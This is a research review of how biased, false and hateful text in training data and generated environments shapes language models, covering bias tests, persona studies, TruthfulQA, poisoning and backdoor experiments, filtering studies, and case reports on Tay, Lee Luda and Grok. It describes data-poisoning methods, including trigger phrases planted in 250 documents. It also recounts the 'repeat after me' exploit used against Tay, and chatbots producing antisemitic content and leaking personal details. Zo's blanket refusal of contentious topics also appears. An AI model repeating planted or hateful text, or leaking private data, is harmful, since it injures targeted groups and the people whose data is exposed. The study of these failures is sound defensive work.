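This makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. English uses "black" in negative phrases such as "black mood" and "black day", and a model that pairs "black" with "tragic" may be reflecting those phrases more than any negative association with Black people. GPT-4's sorting of pleasant and unpleasant words has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues found some bias with African and Arab names, but less than with the word "black".

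Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which sometimes reduces implicit social bias. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word-matching test 50 times on each of 15 stereotypes.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
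| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude row compares one model with and without reasoning. Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens word associations in general, using neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce those associations. The models that improved probably detected a stereotype and corrected for it without losing the association. A generator that quickly writes thousands of character records without reasoning about each one would get little of this benefit.

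Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused 8.7% of prompts that linked a caste with a bad trait, such as being polluted, but only 1.0% of those that linked one with a good trait, such as being pure. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. A safety check that looks for insults would miss flattering stereotypes, such as a simulated temple whose respected members are all Brahmins.

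The paper's broader conclusion needs more caution. The authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products. Their summary says that models counter stereotypes on open tests, but in their own open test of decision-making, the models that answered chose the stereotypical option 98% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini did so every time it answered, compared with 57% in a supposedly more hidden sentence-completion task, the reverse of the pattern in the summary. The scores also leave out refusals, so a model that refused nearly every question and gave one stereotypical answer would get the worst possible score.

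*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that post-training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer, but the biased association still drives its decisions. The dialect results fit this claim well, but it is too general, because some post-training reduces hostility even when the prompt doesn't ask about bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training praised their own group and disparaged others, but only some of those with post-training did.

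An association in a recent model can also be accurate. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied a Dutch street language that mixes in words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and Papiamento. On the word-matching test, models consistently associated its vocabulary with people from migrant backgrounds, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. The 83 Dutch speakers tested made the same association, and Straattaal did develop in neighbourhoods with many migrants. A model needs this association to understand Dutch conversation, but it would do harm if it used the vocabulary to decide who gets a flat. Oldenhof and colleagues also doubt that "implicit" means the same for a model as for a person, since for models it describes an indirect way of asking, not a known mental process.

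### Personas and simulated users

Many environments contain invented people, or personas, such as customers with complaints, patients with symptoms and colleagues with opinions, and a language model often writes them. Tests of these personas are the closest researchers have come to measuring the bias a generator puts into an environment.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) gave several models sets of answers to a personality test and had them invent a person to match each set, including the person's gender, occupation and politics. When the researchers raised the score for psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and disregard for others, several of the models greatly overrepresented LGBTQ+ and non-binary people.

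An invented example shows how this could reach a learner. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 customers for a complaints desk, 100 of them hostile. If 30 of the hostile customers and 45 of the other 900 are LGBTQ+, then 40% of the LGBTQ+ customers are hostile, compared with about 8% of everyone else. A learner rewarded for spotting trouble early would benefit from treating a mention of a same-sex partner as a warning.

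Personas can also be thin or inaccurate without being hostile. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites research showing that model-written personas of people with complex needs can seem informative but often rely on stereotypes and lack the nuance of human-written ones. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study in Bangladesh, had models answer in the role of people of different religions, genders and political loyalties, and compared their answers with those of humans. The human answers were rated higher in every category. A learner trained on simulated Bangladeshi users might therefore do worst with the users its developers know least about.

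Some researchers deliberately include stereotypes so that they can control them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models make up details about their users, includes the prompt that produced 72 of its personas. The prompt instructs another model to write a "ground-truth profile" of 15 attributes, such as diet, pets and living situation, and three facts that the user reveals in conversation. The ground truth is therefore what that model considers plausible. A setting makes the persona stereotypical for its occupation, contrary to the stereotype, or neutral. If every persona were stereotypical, a learner that guessed from stereotypes would usually match the profile. Mixing the three settings removes that advantage, and an environment generator could do the same with almost no extra work.

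None of these studies trained a learner on its personas, and the psychoticism result came from extreme scores that an ordinary generator might never request. Developers of simulated users have not supplied the missing evidence. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a model's biases could exclude some kinds of people from its tests, but leaves checking this to future work.

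### Common falsehoods

A model can get a question wrong because it has learned too little or because it has learned a false belief that people hold. GPT-3 made the first kind of error when it gave 14812 as the answer to 1,241 × 123, which is about a tenth of the correct figure. It made the second kind when it answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the second kind an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false answer that is likely in the text the model learned to predict. As models get better at predicting that text, they should make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

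"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures count "No comment" as a truthful answer. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

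Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, which suggests that they were better at repeating what people say. GPT-3 also treated fiction as fact, answering that all artificial intelligences obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

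The team tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, so the 58% is not an error rate for ordinary questions. This left 437 questions, and the team then wrote another 380 from experience. Some of the questions may exploit oddities of GPT-3 unrelated to human misconceptions.

These results come from older models trained mostly to imitate text. Lin and colleagues predicted that training with other aims would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would. The next models tested, including InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web, did better, as predicted, but still scored well below the human participant. Developers now put far more work into post-training, so the finding about size is weak evidence about current models. A high score today would be hard to interpret anyway, because the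 questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have memorised them.

Quiz questions are also an easier test for an environment generator than the environments it writes. A model that correctly denies that antibiotics cure colds when asked may still write a simulated doctor who routinely prescribes them for colds, because it is portraying a character rather than answering a question. TruthfulQA does not test for this, but a developer could do so by having the model generate a few hundred simulated clinics and counting how often the doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds.

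### Tracing a bias to its source

These tests all start from a finished model and seldom identify the training documents responsible for a bias or falsehood. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learn dialect prejudice from web pages, including parodies of Black speech, and that it remains because developers filter out only open racism. This is plausible, but they did not remove the parodies and retrain. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* develops a method for finding the sources of a bias, but only in embeddings, which are far simpler than the language models that write environments.

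Some biases may not come from any source document. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new social biases while they make decisions and learn from the results. For example, an agent that hires from several groups might have good luck with its first few hires from one group and never give the others a proper trial. A learner in a generated environment could acquire a prejudice in the same way, even if neither the seed pages nor the model that wrote the tasks contained it.

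## Training experiments with false and hateful text

When a model repeats a myth, the myth may come from its corpus, its post-training or the wording of the question. Researchers can separate these causes with training experiments, in which they train the same network on two corpora that differ only in some false or hateful text. Any consistent difference between the resulting models must come from that text. Researchers can't make this comparison with a public chatbot that repeats propaganda, because nobody has trained a second copy of it without the propaganda. Training a network from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models.

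### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Data poisoning means placing material where developers will collect it for training, in order to change a model's behaviour. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comments would get as far as a finished corpus. They multiply three probabilities:

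P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot. Working on saved pages and never on live sites, they put short texts in place of real comments, and 71.9% of these survived when software extracted the text from the page code. Only 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8%, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. The result is

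0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. Out of 100,000 pages, 3,400 would have comments, about 2,440 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and about 134 would enter the corpus.

Graf and colleagues point out that the 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus (0.067%). The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished corpus. The 0.13% also assumes that somebody has planted text on every page with comments, so it is an upper limit and doesn't estimate how much planted text today's corpora contain. It comes from one set of filters, and websites' own defences could lower it.

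The team also had a language model rewrite the pages, as some developers do to improve their training text. About two-thirds of the planted claims remained in the rewritten text. An environment generator does something similar when it turns a page into a task, so rewriting alone probably would not remove a false claim from its seed pages.

### The effect of slanted text on preferences

To see how such text in a corpus affects a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They added short exchanges to the training data that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 exchanges, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. In the test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two answers that were identical except that the company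 names were swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

The table shows how many percentage points the slanted text added to this score, compared with a model of the same size trained without it. The percentages at the top are shares of all training tokens.

| Parameters | Before post-training: 0.001% | Before post-training: 0.01% | Before post-training: 0.1% | After post-training: 0.1% |
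|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

With the highest share of slanted text, the largest model chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time before post-training, compared with 52.5% without slanted text. Post-training on ordinary conversations and safety examples, none of them slanted, reduced the gap from 19 points to 2.6, about 14% of its original size. In the smallest model, 40% of the gap remained.

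This is encouraging for developers whose generator is a large post-trained model. But the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the effect than the 1.3-billion one, so the trend is too uneven to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. Post-training may also have hidden the preference without removing it, as seems to have happened with dialect prejudice. A test closer to a generator's work would have the model write a thousand simulated car dealerships and count how many satisfied customers drive each brand.

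The preferences are also artificial. Ordinary text presumably leaves a small model with little tendency to favor Boeing over Airbus, so a small amount of slanted text can create one. By contrast, a claim that measles vaccines cause autism has to outweigh the many pages that deny it.

### Shares and absolute numbers

At the lowest share in the table, the effect before post-training is almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. A likely reason is that bigger models train on more text. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 0.001% share is roughly 26,000 slanted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Models trained on similar amounts of slanted text moved by similar amounts. The smallest model moved by 9.5 points when trained on about 260,000 slanted tokens (a 0.01% share), and the 709-million-parameter model moved by 11.1 points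 when trained on about 284,000 (a 0.001% share).

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora that contained 100, 250 or 500 documents linking a particular phrase to gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

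In a second experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German when it saw a particular phrase. The number of documents teaching this switch again mattered much more than their share of the training data, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior. The same pattern held when the team gave finished models a shorter round of further training, called fine-tuning.

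The 250 documents have no competition, because no clean document teaches a model what to write after the special phrase. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model believe a medical myth. It is still a reason to be cautious about percentages. If 0.3% of the pages in a corpus promote hate or violence, as GPT-4o's labels suggest for FineWeb, a corpus of a billion pages contains three million such pages. A model could learn a great deal from that many examples, however small their share.

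### Giving a false answer and accepting it

A model may also learn to give a false answer without treating it as true in other contexts. One experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) removed the true versions of some facts from the training text, added 800 false examples for each fact, and trained two small models only on the words of the answer. Both models gave the false answer to all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the truth.

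The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered 10 of 11 reversed questions correctly (reversing "What is the capital of France?" would give "Which country has Paris as its capital?"). It also answered 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions correctly and rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. It had learned only what to say in reply to one form of question. A web-based quiz with a faulty answer key trains a model in a similar way, because it rewards only the answer.

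Faulty answer keys may also harm a model's behaviour beyond the quiz. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Its training answers state false outcomes as plainly as everyday facts, without hedges or corrections. A control set states true outcomes in the same way, because the style of the answers could otherwise be the cause. If the result holds for environments, the most harmful faulty keys would be those that contradict something the model already knows.

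A model's ability to recognise unreliable text depends partly on how falsehoods are distributed in its training data. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear beside other true statements, and false statements beside other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. This separation helped it predict what came next, because one false statement made another more likely. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models supported this account.

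A conspiracy website offers this kind of clue because its false claims appear together. A generator that draws one question from each of ten thousand pages removes the clue, because a faulty question is then just as likely to follow a sound question as a faulty one. Developers could restore it by keeping questions from the same source together.

More pretraining does not reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining continued, models moved back and forth between following what was true and what merely sounded true.

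### Adding hateful text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding hateful text to training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, kept the amount of C4 the same, and trained two models at each step.

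Their reasoning starts from the way networks store concepts. A network represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity (rude, hateful or otherwise abusive language) and medicine had an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the network one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.8 units away from medicine. In a tiny network with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They therefore expected a model that had seen more abuse to represent it more separately, which would make it easier to suppress.

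They measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated rating service, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The prompts came from ToxiGen, which covers 13 demographic groups, and from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on a corpus that was 10% 4chan.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
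|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic on both tests. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the other model. The improvement was small with ordinary fine-tuning and much larger with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Steering, which pushes the network's activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text, produced the lowest toxicity scores. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share of the training data increased to 10%, then rose again beyond that.

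The strong steering results make the 4chan model look better than it is, because steering also damages its ordinary writing. On general web text, strong steering raised the prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the C4 model. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering, which has an error of 2.85, and the C4 model with strong steering. The 4chan model then does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

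Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated strings designed to draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model. This difference of 15 attacks could easily be due to chance.

The experiment does not show why adding 4chan data helped. The forum contains slang, argument and informal writing as well as abuse, and the corpora that included it were larger. Li and colleagues found that moderate amounts also improved general ability, and suggest that linguistic variety may be the reason. A control with the same amount of polite forum text would test whether the abuse itself contributed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) likewise describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, though its filters mostly target repetition and poor quality rather than hatred.

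The 10% share is also more than thirty times the share of pages promoting hate or violence that GPT-4o found in web corpora. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount by experiment, and their results don't show that the web's natural mixture is close to that amount.

### Removing, rewriting and labelling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to handle harmful text in the training corpus of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5. The researchers tried training only on documents that scored 0, then added rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3. For the worst documents, they generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those conversations into articles explaining the ethics. In one rewrite, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching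 becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the photograph to a child.

They then gave each model safety training, fine-tuned it on school mathematics, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
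| With ethical explanations added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

Removing everything unsafe made the model worse, and Maini and colleagues suggest this was because it had not learned how to respond to unsafe material. But the filter was very strict, keeping only documents with a score of 0. A document with a score of 1 may be a history of lynching or a news report about fraud, so the filter also removed many discussions of harm. Losing those discussions could explain why the model was worse, and a filter that removed only the worst documents might have produced a better one. Strict filters can also remove harmless writing by and about minorities.

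The last row of the table reflects two changes. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. Then, at each step of the finished model's writing, the program discarded the half of the candidate texts that the marker was most likely to follow. When the team introduced markers only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

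Both papers report that removing harmful text can backfire, but these figures measure compliance with requests for things like malware or fraud, whereas Li and colleagues measured abusive language. A model might refuse to write malware and still write slurs in a simulated forum where slurs win approval.

Other work also favours rewriting or adding text over deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite toxic passages before training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the corpus improved alignment with little effect on general ability, and without any obvious need to filter the rest. A generator could rewrite its seeds in the same way if it also changed the reward.

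### Dangerous knowledge and abusive habits

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. For one version, they removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 4.96% from a shorter final stage. That model scored 33.9% on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, compared with 43.6% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. General knowledge scores fell by about one point. The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it.

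O'Brien and colleagues then tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt containing several examples of compliance.

They explain the contrast by separating knowledge from *propensities*, their word for tendencies such as writing abuse or trying to help with a harmful request. Dangerous biological knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small part of the corpus, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily infer them. Writing abuse needs no special knowledge, because a model that has learned ordinary insults and names for ethnic groups can combine them even if no training document did so.

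Misinformation fits neither category neatly. "Antibiotics cure colds" is a specific claim, like a fact about a virus, but it appears on many kinds of pages. A filter would have to find nearly all of them, and a model might still produce the claim from the general idea that antibiotics treat infections. Filtering should work better against an elaborate falsehood that appears on few sites, such as an invented quotation.

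Rathi and Radford found another difference between knowledge and abuse. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model previously trained on text with placeholders in place of medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Removing whole documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

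The researchers' explanation is that a model can recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data by the unfamiliar words. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Hateful text can't be recognised this way, because its words also appear in thousands of harmless documents.

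O'Brien and colleagues also report that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. So if an environment shows its learner a web page, cleaning the pretraining corpus would not stop the learner from reading and using what is on the page.

### When to introduce safety data

The order of the training text also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents and refusals. One model received this material from the beginning. Others started with safe text alone and received it after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without warning tags.

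With ordinary text generation, the models that began on safe text and received the additions 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest when pretraining ended. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, as in the earlier study. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the additions at about 20% worked best. But when the program used the warning tags to discard risky candidates, including the additions from the beginning worked best. A developer therefore has to know how the finished model will generate text before choosing when to introduce the additions.

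The additions did not reduce general ability. The model that received them from the start averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the model that never did. On a trivia test, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%, which suggests that the rewritten documents preserved facts that strict filtering had removed.

In this design, a model that receives the additions later also sees fewer of them, so timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the number of added tokens, so quantity cannot explain everything. It could still explain part of the pattern if there is an ideal amount, like the 10% that worked best for Li and colleagues. A comparison that held the total number of added tokens constant and changed only the order would settle this.

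### Must a model recognise hatred to avoid it?

Li et al. and Maini et al. both suggest that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien et al. accept this for behavioural tendencies but reject it for precise knowledge. This distinction explains why removing virology from the training data leaves a model ignorant of virology, while removing abusive text leaves it still able to be abusive but poor at noticing when it is.

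There is some direct evidence that training on toxic text helps a model recognize it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to detect toxic text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it. But the 4chan model also had more components that detected toxicity especially well, and those are the components that steering acts on.

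The evidence does not show that a model must train on raw abuse to recognize it. Maini and colleagues found a lower attack rate when they trained on safe text plus rewritten documents than when they trained on unfiltered text, so explanations of harm may teach recognition just as well. If so, developers could leave hateful text out of the training data and still teach models about it.

Sam and colleagues found that introducing the additions from the start of training made safe and unsafe text easiest to separate in the model's internal activity. With ordinary generation, however, models that received the additions later were safer. A model can evidently distinguish harmful text and still produce it, so safe output must also depend on something else.

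A better test would add equal amounts of three kinds of text to separate copies of one clean corpus: abusive forum posts, explanations of why such posts are abusive, and harmless posts from a similarly informal forum. All the models would then receive the same post-training. For each of three explanations, the table shows whether each addition should make a model easier to detoxify than the clean corpus alone.

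| Added text | Raw abuse is necessary | Recognition is enough | Variety is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanations of abuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless informal posts | No | No | Yes |

In a second test, researchers could suppress the components that detect toxicity in the trained model, then repeat the preference training. If the 4chan model kept its advantage, its ability to recognize toxicity would not be the cause. The tests should also use hateful text in the small proportions found on the web. For false claims, tests could follow *Layer of Truth* (2025), which varies the proportion of false versions of each fact from 10% to 100% during further pretraining and measures the model's preference for the true version.

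### From fixed text to environments

All of these experiments train models on fixed text, and none uses reward in an interactive environment. During pretraining, a model learns that a hateful post is a likely continuation of a hateful thread. In a simulated forum that rewards approval, it would learn to write the post because doing so earns reward. It could also try different insults and keep the ones that earn approval, which it can't do when training on fixed text.

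The order of training makes this difference more serious. The 4chan model was more toxic until a later stage of training, an instruction or steering reduced its toxicity. Environments usually belong to post-training, so a badly designed forum environment could be that later stage and push the model towards abuse. Even harmless training can undo earlier safeguards. Maini and colleagues' standard model almost never complied with harmful requests after safety training, but then training it on school mathematics nearly quadrupled that rate. The models pretrained with rewritten documents and refusals changed much less.

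The size of the models tested also makes these results harder to apply. The largest model in the poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the models in the main experiments on hateful text had between one and two billion. Larger models lost more of the slanted preferences in post-training, but they may be better at working out what a simulated audience wants.

Researchers could extend Li and colleagues' experiment to measure the effect of an environment. They could give the C4 and 4chan models the same post-training, then train copies of each in two forums with identical threads. One forum would reward replies that its hateful members approve of, and the other would reward good moderation. The researchers would then test every copy on ordinary conversations unrelated to the forums. If copies from the approval forum were more toxic than copies from the moderation forum, the reward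 would be the cause, since both forums contained the same hateful text. If the 4chan models resisted this effect better than the C4 models, early exposure to hateful text would have protected them against a harmful reward, which is the situation that matters for environment generators.

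## Case reports of chatbots that took up hateful or false material

The training experiments used small models and text that researchers had chosen. Public chatbots have received hateful and false material on a larger scale, often from people trying to provoke them. The resulting failures have differed, though journalists tend to explain them by saying that the chatbot learned from the internet. One chatbot repeated users' words on request, another had been trained by its company on private messages, and a third had instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering. A filter on web pages would have done little to prevent any of these failures.

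### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging services. It wrote like a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft trained it on anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it "was made up". Microsoft took the chatbot offline within a day.

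Microsoft apologised for its chatbot Tay in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company wrote that it had filtered Tay heavily, stress-tested it and run user studies, but had overlooked this attack.

The attack on Tay seems to have been very simple. A software developer who writes the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced it through posts on 4chan, the forum whose text Li and colleagues later added to their training data. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on the day of release, and for almost six hours members baited the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later another member posted instructions.

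Copying a sentence on command requires no learning. The blogger first wrote that the copied phrases had entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations, but retracted the claim the same day after finding no example of it.

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of Tay's worst tweets were copies, but that others came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this as language that Tay had absorbed from trolls. The blogger considers it an ordinary mistake by a program that strings together associations from a large corpus. Either could be right, because people were arguing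 online about Hitler and atheism long before 2016, and Tay could have picked up the connection without trolls. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now" within 15 hours, which doesn't suggest a settled opinion.

Microsoft could find the source of Tay's remarks by giving the same prompts to a copy saved before the release. If that copy produced similar remarks, they came from the original corpus, and if it didn't, they probably came from the day's conversations. Outsiders can't run this test, and New America points out that Microsoft described the training material only as "public data".

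A much smaller chatbot provides better evidence of learning. Its developer, whom the blogger quotes, reported that it "went casually racist" a day or two after activation, and used the logs to trace this to one particularly vitriolic user. The developer left it running, and some months later it still made racist remarks, but less often. This is one anonymous anecdote, but it shows how a single person can affect a program that imitates its users, and that later conversation may weaken the effect without removing it.

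Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that any software that changes in response to the public is vulnerable in this way, so its developers should expect trouble. They criticise Microsoft for giving Tay no way to judge the credibility of the people talking to it. They also think that close human monitoring would have kept the offensive tweets from the public and denied the trolls their audience. Such monitoring would have been hard at Tay's pace of about 100 tweets a minute, unless an automatic filter had first picked out the doubtful ones.

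Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, refused to discuss politics, religion and other contentious topics, and left the conversation if the user persisted. This removes many opportunities for abuse, but it also means the chatbot cannot answer sincere questions about those topics.

### Lee Luda

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot that the company ScatterLab ran from late 2020 until early 2021. ScatterLab had trained it on private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. Oh (2025) reports in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that the chatbot disclosed personal details and produced hate speech and sexual content. ScatterLab suspended the service, was fined by the government, and drew up an ethics checklist for chatbots.

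The training conversations were private messages to friends and partners, not text from the open web, and the people who wrote them were not trying to shock an audience or corrupt a chatbot. Users who provoked Luda after its release may have caused some of the hateful replies, but the personal details must have come from the data ScatterLab had collected. Private conversation contains prejudice too, and people may express it more freely when they trust the reader.

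A developer who replaces web pages with a company's own chat logs avoids spam and planted propaganda, but still gets ordinary prejudice and adds a privacy problem. Filters made for web pages will also work poorly on chat logs. C4's rules, for example, would discard most private messages for being too short or lacking a full stop, whether or not they were hateful.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it suggested that Hitler would be the best person to deal with anti-white hatred. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that Grok also blamed extreme anti-white activism on people with Jewish surnames. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

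xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three faulty instructions:

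- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

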